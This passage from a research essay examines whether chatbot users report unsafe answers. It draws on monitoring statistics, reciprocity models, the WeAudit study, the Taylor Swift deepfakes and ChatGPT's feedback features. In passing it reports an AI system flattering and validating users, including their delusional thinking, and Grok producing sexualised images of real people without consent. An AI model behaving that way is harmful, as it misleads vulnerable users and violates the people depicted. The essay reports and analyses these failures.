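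Complaints can also push a company towards a less safe product. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts considered it safer, but some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. By October Sam Altman was ready to let ChatGPT be friendlier again, and the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. If OpenAI had judged safety by the number of complaints, GPT-5 might have looked more harmful than the model it replaced.

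### Finding harm without waiting for reports

Companies could look for serious harms that users miss. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company does this for violence and other misuse. Software scans what people write and do, using classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, lists of blocked material and tools that recognise copies of known files. Trained staff then review what it flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They may dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police. Banned users can appeal.

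Monitoring can detect harms that nobody would report, such as fraud by someone who is happy with the chatbot's help. It can also count people who don't know that they are in trouble. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Very few people in that condition are likely to report that the chatbot is making them worse.

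Searching for rare harms also produces many false alarms. Suppose software checks a million conversations, of which 0.076%, or 760, are severe cases of the kind that Sharma and colleagues found. Suppose also, using invented rates, that it catches 90% of the severe cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would find 684 real cases and nearly 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 16 would be right. At 100 million conversations a day, staff would get more than a million alerts, and if each person could review 200 of them, the company would need over 5,000 reviewers.

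OpenAI seems to have had far fewer people than that. Al-Sibai, in the news site Futurism, quotes the company as saying that "a small team" reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that couldn't keep up with disturbing content among millions of messages. A company can reduce alerts by making its software less sensitive, but then it will miss more real cases.

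Software can also misclassify what it finds. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without capturing the user's intent. For example, a novelist and someone planning a poisoning may ask similar questions. Some dangers appear only over a long conversation in which each message looks harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes to help the model detect such risks, so OpenAI was still working on the problem a year after the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

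A company can also fail to look for the right harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm after the emails to Altman arrived, so unexpected messages from users can help a company decide what its software should look for.

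Monitoring software might also miss the wrong dose, because the parent's question is innocent, the answer sounds calm, and neither breaks a rule. To catch the error, the software would have to determine the right dose for a child of that age and weight. If OpenAI had software that could do this reliably, it could use it to correct the answer before the parent saw it. A pharmacist who asked the same question might spot the error at once.

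Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A person who sends a safety report chooses to share one conversation, while a company that scans for danger examines conversations that people thought were private. Al-Sibai describes users' anger when OpenAI disclosed that it might pass threats to the police. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. Those prompts were not being read for safety review, but users who learn about the practice may be less willing to discuss the problems that a safety team most needs to know about.

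### When one report is enough

Supporters of voluntary reporting reply that a chatbot has millions of users, so the company doesn't need every one of them to notice a failure. A few reports can be enough, as with drug side effects.

Suppose that *n* people meet the same failure and each has the same chance *p* of reporting it. (In the earlier formulas, *p* was the chance of a fix.) Each person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

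1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one person in a thousand reports, so that *p* is 0.1%, a failure that 10,000 people meet is almost certain to produce a report. A failure that 50 people meet has only about a 5% chance. These reporting rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them:

| People who meet the failure | 0.01% report | 0.1% report | 1% report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
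| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Under the formula, common failures are more likely to be reported. If thousands of parents ask about the same painkiller, a few of them may be nurses or may check the packet, so the company can learn about the error even if most users miss it. Motives do matter here, because raising *p* from 0.01% to 0.1% makes it more than six times as likely that someone will report a failure that 1,000 people encounter.

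Even with more reporting, rare failures may still be missed, and these can be very serious. A chatbot might give dangerous advice only to people who write in a particular language and have a particular illness. If there are 50 such people, the failure would more likely than not go unreported even if the reporting rate rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

Even when a report is almost certain to arrive, it may arrive late. When *p* is 0.1%, the first report comes on average from the thousandth person to encounter the failure. That delay may be acceptable if the failure is a rude joke, but if it is a wrong dose, 999 families might already have seen it.

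The formula also assumes that people's decisions are independent, meaning that one person's failure to report doesn't affect the odds that the next person will. That is doubtful for outputs that users enjoy or can't recognise as unsafe, because the same cause stops all of them from reporting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a failure is invisible to everyone, and a 50% chance that it is visible and 0.2% of people report it. The average reporting rate is still 0.1%, but with 10,000 users the chance of at least one report falls from nearly 100% to about 50%. Adding more users wouldn't raise it above 50%, because none of them would report an invisible failure.

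The calculation can also fail when people behave alike. If everyone thinks the company already knows about an error, they may all stay silent. If people who report to AI companies are as politically active as the users of the German portal, a failure that mainly affects less active people will have a lower *p* than average. A public scandal can instead bring thousands of reports about one failure, but the company may learn little from them that it didn't learn from the first few.

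Staff also have to understand the reports when they triage them. If they understand one report in ten, independently of the others, the effective reporting rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. With 10,000 users, the chance that the company learns of the failure falls to 63%. The chance would be much lower if staff dismissed every report of that type for the same reason, for instance because their guidelines treated wrong doses as ordinary mistakes.

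Staff may reasonably wait for several reports before they investigate, since one could be a misunderstanding. If they wait for three, a failure that 1,000 people encounter has an 8% chance of being investigated when *p* is 0.1%, compared with 63% if they act on the first report. They also have to recognise that the three reports describe the same failure, even though the users probably worded their questions differently. A clear report that staff can check is therefore as useful as several vague ones.

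### What makes an ordinary user's report usable

The best evidence on how to get clear reports from ordinary users comes from *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a website where people could test Stable Diffusion, an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions, and report harmful results. Before building it, they watched 11 people try to find harmful images. All 11 struggled to say which part of an image was harmful and why, even when they sensed that something was wrong.

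The researchers also interviewed seven people who worked on AI products in industry. These practitioners wanted to know what a user had seen, why the user thought it was harmful, and to whom. The WeAudit form asks these questions separately. It then asks what a fixed output would look like, because the answer often makes the complaint clearer even if the company never adopts the suggestion. Users can also mark the images that matter most and say whether the problem affects them or people they know.

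A chatbot company could ask the parent similar questions. A report that said only "bad answer" would give staff almost nothing to investigate. A more useful report would say that the chatbot gave a dose for a three-year-old, that the amount could poison the child, and that a pharmacist had recommended a much smaller dose. The parent might not know the right dose, but could still explain what made them suspicious.

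Deng and colleagues tested the website with 45 students at an American university, who wrote 164 reports. They then showed reports to ten people who evaluated AI systems in industry, all of whom thought the reports would help them understand and reduce harms. Dozens of reports were still hard to interpret, even with the form. Some students said it was difficult to explain a harm without knowing who would use the image and for what. This may be easier in a chatbot, where the conversation often shows what the user was trying to do.

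The website also helped people notice harms they would have missed. It could show the results of two descriptions side by side, and 74% of the reports involved such a comparison. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with those for "Indian people", which were much better quality. Seeing what other people get may therefore help users recognise some harmful outputs that they otherwise couldn't.

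The reports covered some harms much better than others. Of the labels that students chose for affected groups, 37% were about race and 32% about gender, while some combinations, such as disability and education, never appeared. The website showed users which topics others had neglected, which led some to explore them, but large gaps remained. Examples of known harms helped people get started but also encouraged them to send close variations, so more reports don't necessarily cover more kinds of failure.

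The researchers recruited 84 online workers to test whether other people could understand the reports. On average, about 80% of the workers who checked a report said they understood why its writer thought the output was harmful. When they didn't, the usual reason was unclear writing. But in a few cases the whole research team understood a report that most of the workers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people in minority groups that were poorly represented among the workers. A company that discards reports when most reviewers don't understand them may lose the warnings that its own staff are least able to provide.

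Some of the industry evaluators found it useful when other users expressed surprise at a report. One said this showed how people might react if the image appeared on Twitter, which would help developers decide what to fix first. Deng and colleagues worry that setting priorities this way puts the company's reputation ahead of the people affected. It would also favour harms like the soggy cereal cafe, which look ridiculous to everyone, over a wrong dose that looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the right one.

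The study is only a partial guide to voluntary reporting in a chatbot. The industry evaluators imagined how they would use the reports but didn't change a model because of them. The students had an introduction to AI harms and 40 minutes set aside to look for them, and they took more than 12 minutes on average to submit their first report. Most parents won't spend that long testing a chatbot while a child is ill. The company could instead ask the model the same question several times and warn the parent if the doses differed, although this would not help if the model gave the same wrong dose every time.

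## Whether generalised reciprocity survives among strangers

The four views differ on whether generalised reciprocity can last among millions of people who never meet. The research on this seems at first to conflict. In most mathematical models of evolution, generalised reciprocity dies out in large groups, but people in experiments pass kindness on to strangers. None of this research involved an AI product.

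### Why a chain of help rarely comes back

The best-known model is Nowak and Roch's, from *Upstream reciprocity and the evolution of gratitude* (2007). One person helps a stranger. The helper loses *c*, and the stranger gains a larger amount, *b*. A stranger who passes help on then helps another person chosen at random, also losing *c*. The chain continues until it reaches a defector, someone who accepts help but never gives any.

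Each person who passes the help on gains *b* − *c*, and the defector who ends the chain gains *b*. The person who started the chain loses *c* and can recover it only if the chain comes back to them. That is very unlikely in a large, well-mixed population, where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else.

A formula from van Doorn and Taborsky (2011), in *The Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity on Social Interaction Networks*, shows how often it has to come back. If a chain returns to its starter *k* times on average, the starter receives *k* benefits and pays *k* + 1 costs, so helping pays when:

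*kb* > (*k* + 1)*c*

If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, *k* has to be more than 0.25, which means more than one return for every four chains a person starts. That could happen in a small circle of friends, but among ten million strangers *k* is practically zero.

*Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that making help more valuable doesn't sustain generalised reciprocity in an infinitely large, well-mixed population. Suppose a share *x* of people pass help on, and a share *h* of those people feel grateful enough to help at any given time. Each act of help gives the recipient *b* and takes *c* from the helper. Reciprocators and defectors meet the same mix of people, so both receive *xhb* on average. But reciprocators also lose *hc* by helping, so they are worse off than defectors by *hc* however large *b* is. If people who do better have more offspring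 or more imitators, defectors take over.

Nowak and Roch concluded that generalised reciprocity can't evolve alone but can evolve alongside direct or spatial reciprocity. With direct reciprocity, people return help to their helper with probability *r*. The helper then gets back *rb* on average, so passing help on leaves them better off when *rb* > *c*. With spatial reciprocity, people mostly help their neighbours. If they stand in a ring and each passes help to the left or right at random, a chain of help often returns to the person who started it.

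Chatbot users have no neighbours in this sense, because a corrected answer goes to whoever asks next. But a company that replies to reports offers something like direct reciprocity, so Nowak and Roch's result gives the guarded view some theoretical support.

Pal and colleagues dispute the part about direct reciprocity. In their simulations, players could adopt any of the three kinds of reciprocity, and adding generalised reciprocity to the options usually reduced cooperation. While everybody is cooperating, people who pass help on to others do as well as people who return it to their helper, so the first group can replace the second by chance. Defectors can then exploit the people who pass help on, because those people help anyone after being helped, including people who never help.

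Pal and colleagues think the models give different results because Nowak and Roch's players return a favour only after receiving one, which works more like a reward. A company's reply to a report also rewards a particular act, so Nowak and Roch's model may be closer to the parent's situation.

### Small groups and close neighbours

Generalised reciprocity does better in small groups. In *Evolution of cooperation by generalized reciprocity*, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2005) modelled individuals who repeatedly meet different partners within a small group. Each treats its next partner as the last one treated it, without needing to recognise anybody. Cooperation can emerge and last under this rule because help in a small group soon returns to the individual who gave it.

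Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, explain why this advantage disappears. In a group of three, Ann helps Ben, who helps Carla, who helps Ann. In a larger group, help has to pass through more people before it returns, and any one of them can break the chain by forgetting or refusing. The amount of help that comes back is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the group size, so a group of 1,000 returns about a hundredth as much as a group of ten.

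Powers and Lehmann conclude that no form of reciprocity can sustain cooperation in very large groups without other support. They think large human societies cooperate through institutions that make rules and can punish people who break them. This is close to the view that reporting needs pay, protection or a legal duty.

Large groups also leave little room for forgiveness. Pal and colleagues calculated how often people can help after a refusal without making it worthwhile for others to stop helping. When people expect to go on meeting indefinitely, their formula for generalised reciprocity in a group of *n* people simplifies to:

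(*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *c*(*n* − 2))

If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, people can help after about 31% of refusals in a group of ten, 7.5% in a group of 50 and 0.4% in a group of 1,000. Under direct reciprocity, the figure is 80% regardless of group size. Such forgiveness matters because a person refused help by mistake may refuse the next person, who may then refuse someone else. In the simulations, populations of 50 that used only generalised reciprocity ended up mostly defecting.

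Animals don't mix at random, and van Doorn and Taborsky tested whether their social ties affect the evolution of generalised reciprocity. One of their networks came from 62 bottlenose dolphins with 159 ties between them. If the recipient of help gained five times what the helper lost, natural selection favoured paying help forward only once 71% of the dolphins were already doing so. If the recipient gained ten times as much, the threshold fell to 44%. In simulations with the lower benefit, the population sometimes passed the threshold by chance, and paying help forward was then fairly stable. Over the long run, about 75% of the dolphins did so.

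Van Doorn and Taborsky found that generalised reciprocity did best in networks that had few ties and were divided into separate communities, which limited contact with defectors. Generalised reciprocity also did better with few ties in Dubey and Chakraborty's simulations. When they included individuals who help only those with a good reputation, it was most common among individuals with about three to five neighbours each.

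Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, found that triangles, in which two friends of the same person are also friends with each other, do little to promote cooperation in a large network. An AI company therefore can't assume that generalised reciprocity will work just because its users belong to ordinary social networks.

Generalised reciprocity might survive more easily in a smaller community, such as a forum of nurses who use the same chatbot and tell one another about its mistakes. The nurses could see one another's efforts and benefit from them repeatedly. But if one of them reported a wrong dose to the company, most of the benefit would still go to people outside the forum.

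### Remembering more than the last encounter

Generalised reciprocity needs small groups in some models, but Barta, McNamara and colleagues (2011) showed in *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity* that it can evolve in large ones if individuals base their decisions on an internal state. This state is something like a mood that changes after each encounter and carries over to the next, so it reflects more than the latest encounter. *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas* (2018) similarly describes generalised reciprocity as an internal cooperative state that captures past experience.

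Whether generalised reciprocity survives among strangers depends on whether people act only on their last encounter or on a mood built up over many. Suppose nine people have helped you and a tenth refuses. If you copy your last encounter, you refuse the next person, and the chain of help ends. If you act on your mood, the refusal lowers it a little, but you probably still help. If you keep meeting people who refuse, you eventually stop helping, which limits how much you lose.

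Dubey and Chakraborty's simulations suggest that a longer memory can also reduce cooperation. Their reciprocators were either grateful or ungrateful, and in one version only newborns were sure to start out grateful. Many reciprocators survived in that version, even when no one helped on the basis of reputation. But in large populations they hardly cooperated, because most had met a defector, become ungrateful and stayed that way.

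Chatbot users could be in a similar position. Millions might be willing to report an answer if they felt that other users had protected them, but the company might still receive few reports because hardly anyone has felt that way.

Reputation can help generalised reciprocity survive. When Dubey and Chakraborty added individuals who help only those with a good reputation, cooperation rose in all three versions of the model. Generalised reciprocity also became more common in two versions, but it became rarer in the one with lasting ingratitude, because the added individuals refused to help ungrateful reciprocators as well as defectors. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) finds that a strategy combining generalised reciprocity with reputation-based helping lets helpers and free-riders coexist in games where a contribution benefits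 only other people. A safety report also benefits almost only other people, but it is usually private, so reputation can't support it in the same way.

### People who already have the motive

These models are about how a trait could spread and survive. An AI company has an easier problem, because its users already have whatever habits and feelings evolution and upbringing gave them. A taste for sugar may have evolved when sugar was scarce, but people still have it now that sugar is plentiful. Gratitude could likewise have evolved in small groups and still affect how people treat strangers online.

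Pal and colleagues accept that people in experiments who have been helped go on to help someone else, although their model predicts that this should be rare. They suggest that the behaviour arose for reasons other than material gain, and cite a brain study that linked it to empathy. The failure of generalised reciprocity in a model is therefore weak evidence that people won't report unsafe outputs.

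The models matter more if users learn from results. In Pal and colleagues' simulations, players tend to imitate others who do better, so the process can represent either natural selection or people changing their habits. But chatbot users have little to imitate, because they can't see who reports or whether reporters do better or worse. They can learn only from what happens to their own reports, which is the guarded view's concern.

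### What people pass on in experiments

The experiments leave little doubt that receiving help makes some people more likely to help someone else, but the effect is often small. In the token game run by Melamed and colleagues, people passed on about 0.13 of each extra token they received. The game also tested whether one form of reciprocity displaces another, and each form kept its effect when the others were present. This result is more encouraging than the simulations in which generalised reciprocity collapsed once it had to compete.

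Still, an effect of 0.13 fades quickly along a chain. If receiving one extra token leads someone to give 0.13 more, and the next person responds in the same proportion, that person gives only about 0.017 more. The whole chain adds about 0.15 tokens to the original gift.

Other games have produced larger effects. In *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks*, Fowler and Christakis (2010) analysed games in which players contributed to a shared pot in small groups that changed every round. They estimated that other players' responses tripled each extra contribution over the course of the game. But those players made the same kind of decision at the same time and learned what the others in their group had given, whereas a chatbot user doesn't know whether others have sent reports.

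People also respond less to strangers in general than to a particular partner. *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation* found in behavioural experiments that both mutual cooperation and mutual refusal had more influence on whether people cooperated next when the game involved direct rather than generalised reciprocity.

In a field study, *How Does the Effort Spent to Hold a Door Affect Verbal Thanks*, people said thank you more often when someone had made more effort to hold a door for them. But when a different person then asked them to take a survey, those who had seen more effort were no more likely to agree and spent no longer on it. People who had said thank you were also no more helpful than those who hadn't. One possible explanation is that people pass on help to a third person only after a larger favour.

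If so, correcting a dangerous dose should inspire more reports than correcting a clumsy joke, provided people know about the correction. It also matters whether the helper meant to help. *Behavioral Intention Promotes Generalized Reciprocity* found this in the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has to accept. A user may therefore respond less to a correction that looks like routine maintenance than to one that another person took the trouble to request.

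People pass on bad treatment too, as the title of *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* indicates. A user who feels mistreated by a company might therefore be less inclined to help the next user, although people's behaviour in a game with each other is weak evidence of how they would respond to a company they resent.

Evidence from an online community gives more reason to think the motive lasts. Baker and Bulkley (2014), in *Paying It Forward vs. Rewarding Reputation*, studied a network whose members posted requests for help and answered one another. People who had received help were more likely to help others, and this effect was stronger and more lasting than the effect of reputation. In the Stack Overflow experiment, one anonymous upvote encouraged people to answer more questions, which is consistent with this finding if an upvote counts as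 a small favour from a stranger.

In both communities, people knew that somebody had done something for them, and this can matter a lot. In *The Social Contagion of Generosity*, receiving help made people more generous to strangers, but observing others' generosity could make them less generous, especially if they had received nothing themselves. People who see many others helping may conclude that their own help isn't needed. An AI company that advertised how many reports it received might therefore discourage some users from sending one.

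### People who give only if others do

Many people will contribute to a shared good if they think others are contributing. Economists call this conditional cooperation. It overlaps with generalised reciprocity, but the person needn't have received any particular favour.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) tested whether people contribute more when others do. They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off. The students said how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give. About half gave more when others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did.

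When groups play such games repeatedly, contributions usually start at around half of what people have and then fall. Selfish players are only part of the reason. Suppose seven people in a group of ten match the previous round's average contribution and the other three give nothing. The seven would keep giving 10 tokens each indefinitely if the other three did too. Instead, an average that starts at 10 tokens falls to 7, then 4.9, then 3.4, and is about 1.7 after five rounds.

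A few people who give regardless of what others give can stop the collapse. If one of the seven always gives 10 tokens and the other six match the average, the average settles at 2.5, and that one person supplies two-fifths of the total.

In this simplified game, dutiful people contribute and also keep conditional cooperators contributing. Duty was the most common motive among the people who reported to the German portal, and a chatbot presumably has dutiful users too. But dutiful users can influence others in this way only if the others know about their contributions.

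After each round, players in these games usually learn how much the group gave, but chatbot users don't find out how many people report unsafe answers. This may slow the decline in cooperation, because users don't see others failing to report. But conditional cooperators have to guess how many others report, and those who have never met anyone who has done so will probably guess low.

### What a one-minute report returns

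An example with invented figures illustrates how much reciprocity would have to add to overcome the free-rider problem. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users, a report takes one minute, and one report in 500 leads to a fix. Each fix saves 50,000 later users five minutes each, perhaps because they no longer have to check a bad answer.

A fix saves 250,000 minutes in total, so one report has an expected value of 500 minutes to the group. If the reporter is no more likely than any other user to benefit, their own share is 500 minutes divided by 50 million, or about 0.0006 seconds.

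Reciprocity could close this gap only if one report led other people to send more. Each extra report would also be worth about 0.0006 seconds to the original reporter, so 100,000 of them would be needed to make up for the minute spent reporting. The tripling that Fowler and Christakis found would fall far short, and the effect in the token game is smaller still.

Now suppose that one user in a hundred sends a report each year, and that each report concerns a different error. The 500,000 reports save the average user five minutes a year. People who reported come out four minutes ahead, and everyone else five. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because many reports would repeat one another. Powers and Lehmann expect such diminishing returns from almost any kind of help in a large group.

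These figures don't affect every motive equally. Someone who reports because they expect their own report to bring them help is mistaken, and may stop if they realise it. A conditional cooperator needs only to believe that enough other people report. An altruist may gladly spend one minute to save strangers 500. Someone who reports out of gratitude isn't calculating a return, so the size of the group needn't put them off.

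Generalised reciprocity among strangers is more likely to survive as gratitude or a sense of fairness than as an expectation of getting something back. People who flag posts and expect others to do the same may see this as a fair arrangement or as a personal bargain, and only the bargain depends on a return.

### Help that nobody notices

Gratitude has a different weakness, because it depends on people knowing that someone has helped them. Participants in the experiments know because they receive tokens or money, or someone holds a door for them, but a parent who gets a corrected dose from a chatbot usually doesn't know that anyone helped.

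*What is gratitude research missing?* describes early research in which gratitude depended on whether the helper meant to help, how much the helper gave up, and how valuable the help was. When a correction to a chatbot is unannounced, the parent has no evidence of any of the three. The researchers asked people about imaginary situations, so the findings may not match what people feel in real ones.

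An outcome notice doesn't prompt gratitude in the people a report protected, because it goes only to the person who sent the report. The company would have to tell the protected users too. For example, it could add a note under the corrected dose saying that an earlier answer was wrong and that another user took the time to report it.

A worried parent would learn from such a note that the chatbot had recently made a dangerous mistake. That might be useful, but it could also make them distrust a correct answer. The company would need to be sure that the report had led to the change. It might also have to limit the notes to serious errors, since people could soon ignore notes that appeared under every answer.

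A company could test the idea by showing the note to a randomly chosen half of the users who receive a corrected answer. It could then compare how many useful safety reports each half sends over the following year. Reports are probably so rare that the trial would need hundreds of thousands of users in each half, but a large chatbot has that many.

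## Whether people report an AI answer that only they have seen

Most of the evidence that people report content for one another's benefit comes from social media, where many people see the same post. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one person, who may not have the same motive to report it. The settings also differ in whether the content has a visible victim, whether people can see one another reporting, whether they can tell that something was removed, and how much a report reveals about the person who sends it.

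### Fans who reported deepfakes of Taylor Swift

Generalised reciprocity is most likely to motivate reports when AI-made content appears in public. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X. According to NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X*, they got more than 27 million views in 19 hours before X suspended the account that posted them.

Newell and Riedl (2025) interviewed Swift's fans about the deepfake incident. Fans quickly reported the images, and some searched for more to report, as Zhang and colleagues mention. They also flooded X and the related hashtags with other pictures and videos to make the deepfakes harder to find. X eventually blocked all searches for Swift for a time.

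Almost everything about the setting favoured reporting. The fans all saw the same images, and they knew and loved the victim. They organised in small group chats and through trending hashtags, according to the Press Herald, so they knew others were reporting too. They could check whether an image had gone, and reporting someone else's post revealed little about themselves.

Some fans said that mass reporting had brought the images down. It may have helped, but public outrage over the incident also gave X reason to act. Copies kept circulating after the suspension, so the fans could see that they had only partly succeeded.

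Generalised reciprocity was probably not the main motive. Newell and Riedl discuss reporting as a civic responsibility, which sounds more like duty. Fans may also have acted out of loyalty to a singer who had given them a lot of pleasure, which is closer to direct reciprocity. Neither motive requires fans to think that strangers would do the same for them.

A better test would be whether people make the same effort for someone they have never heard of. New America's *Utilizing the Online Crowd* argued that this kind of mobilisation should serve everyone, especially less powerful people, but most victims have no fans who could organise on their behalf.

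People who report on behalf of a victim they don't know may also see their reports fail. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) describes a test in which researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X, then reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. Being able to see whether a public post has been removed therefore encourages people to report only if the platform removes what they flag. If the post stays up, they can see that flagging it didn't work.

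### A chatbot that answers in public

Grok, xAI's chatbot, could help separate the effect of AI on reporting from the effect of privacy. Users can summon it in a public thread on X, where everyone can read its answer.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public Grok conversations from February and March 2026. They examined roughly 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image, and estimated that about 3% produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. About 86% of the conversations in that 3% targeted a single person. Private individuals made up 23% of the targets, and celebrities 24%.

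Anyone reading such a thread can see the request and the image, and may recognise the victim. A bystander could report the image for her sake, just as they might flag an abusive post, even though a chatbot made it. If bystanders often reported these images while users rarely reported dangerous answers in private chats, privacy would be a more likely explanation than reluctance to report AI. Fontana and colleagues call for effective reporting mechanisms, but they counted images rather than reports, so their study can't show how often bystanders report such images.

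Their software couldn't retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, probably because users had deleted some and X had taken down others. Someone who had reported one of these images would know that it was gone, but not whether their report was the reason.

### Objections to AI-made posts

Volunteers on other sites also flag AI-made content, but usually because a machine wrote it or because it is low quality, not because it is dangerous. In the summer of 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 volunteer moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI-generated posts (*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, 2025).

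Nine of the moderators said AI posts fell below their community's standards, and ten worried about losing human connection or straining relationships between members. A moderator of a forum where people practise writing fiction complained that those who paste a prompt into ChatGPT get no practice. That objection would apply equally to a harmless, well-written story.

A few objections did concern harm. Four moderators worried about false information, and one from a cryptocurrency forum described promoters who used AI to write posts that looked like independent research and might influence buyers. A wrong painkiller dose on a parenting forum would be similar, because it would be dangerous whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

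Seven of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed had ordinary members help find AI posts, and one called users "the first line of defense". Members can see the forum they are protecting, and they benefit when others protect it. But suspicion of AI also led members to accuse one another. These accusations are hard to check because detection software is unreliable, which leaves moderators to rely on clues such as repetitive wording or a sudden change in someone's style. A report of a wrong dose is easier to settle because a pharmacist can check the dose without knowing who wrote it.

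Wikipedia's volunteers have built up shared knowledge about what to flag. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) examined the reasons that 797 editors gave for tagging text as AI-written. Editors keep a public list of the signs of AI writing. They add signs mentioned in tags to the list, and other editors then use it to justify new tags. Sixty-six of the 797 had also worked on the list.

This looks a lot like generalised reciprocity, because each editor can use what strangers have noticed and add to it for the next editor. But the study examined why editors suspected AI, not why they volunteered, and they may have done so simply because they care about Wikipedia. It does show that people who flag content can learn from one another when their reasons are public. Users who report privately to a chatbot company can't learn from each other's reports.

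Some people object to AI-made posts because of reciprocity. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), two participants wanted clear moderation of AI posts to keep reciprocity in their communities from eroding. People who answer strangers' questions for free may feel cheated if others paste in a chatbot's text. On Codidact, a network of volunteer question-and-answer sites, a user complained that people posted ChatGPT's answers without even reading them. In response, Codidact added a flag for AI text posted without attribution, according to *Add new global flag reason*. The user had expected more people to flag such posts if it took less typing.

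Some people may flag AI content to improve their own feeds. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand "AI slop" (low-quality AI content), notes that recommendation algorithms treat likes and shares as signs of interest. This leaves users to keep slop out of their feeds themselves.

Few of these reasons apply to a private chat. Someone who opens ChatGPT has chosen to ask an AI, so they won't report an answer for being AI-made. They also have no forum to protect or feed to clean up. For the parent who is told the wrong dose, the only remaining reason to report the answer is that it is dangerous.

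### What changes in a private chat

The three settings compare as follows:

| | Post on a shared feed | Grok's answer in a public thread | Answer in a private chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else sees it | Possibly millions of people | Anyone who reads the thread | Usually nobody |
| Visible victim | Often a particular person or group | Often the person in the picture | Often the user or someone close to them, while later victims are unknown |
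| Seeing others report | Sometimes, through hashtags, friends or replies | Sometimes, through replies | No |
| Seeing the result | The post disappears or stays up | The image disappears or stays up | Only by asking again, which is unreliable |
| What a report reveals | Little, unless the reporter is the victim | Little, unless the reporter is the victim | Often the reporter's own questions |

Privacy could make the parent feel more responsible for reporting the answer, because they know that nobody else has seen it. Someone who sees a racist post with 10,000 views can assume that somebody else has flagged it. The parent might make a similar assumption if they think many other parents have received the same answer.

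The other differences mostly discourage reporting. The parent would be protecting children who haven't yet fallen ill, and may find it hard to make time for that while their own child is unwell. The report would also reveal details of their child's illness, and even some people who flagged other users' posts worried about their own privacy.

Asking the chatbot again is a poor way to find out whether a report worked, because its answers vary. Suppose the model gives the wrong dose 20% of the time and the company has changed nothing. The parent who asks once more has an 80% chance of getting the right dose and may conclude that the company has fixed the problem. The chance of getting only right answers from the unchanged model doesn't fall below 5% until the parent has asked 14 times.

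### Feedback that stays between one user and OpenAI

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, argue that the design of ChatGPT's feedback features isolates users from one another. They studied the interface's "affordances", meaning what its design makes easy, difficult or impossible for users. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and checked the interface again in May 2024, so their account doesn't cover later changes.

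Quick individual ratings were easy, and 76% of respondents had given a thumbs up or down, while 29% had written a comment. But users couldn't discuss an answer with one another inside ChatGPT, send feedback as a group, or change their feedback after sending it. A parent who gave a thumbs up to an answer with the wrong dose, then heard the right dose from a pharmacist the next day, couldn't have taken the rating back. To rate the answer, the pharmacist would have had to open ChatGPT and get it to make the same mistake.

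The features had also become narrower. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it asked for feedback about harmful outputs and ran a competition in which people described possible risks in their own words. Winners received $500 in OpenAI credits. By May 2024, users who gave a thumbs down saw a set of categories in place of the earlier empty text box. Cooper and Zafiroglu think OpenAI moved from the varied feedback it first wanted towards feedback it could process easily. They worry that users will come to see rating performance as their only role.

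The survey partly supports this worry. The 152 people who had written comments chose their reasons from a list, and the researchers gave extra weight to each person's main reason. Contributing to AI development scored highest, at 159, while expressing social or ethical concerns scored lowest of the named reasons, at 32. Respondents seem to have viewed themselves more as helping to improve a product than as warning people about it.

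However, like the survey of the German portal's users, this one didn't list reciprocity as a possible answer. It also didn't list helping other users. The comments included all kinds of feedback, and few may have been safety reports.

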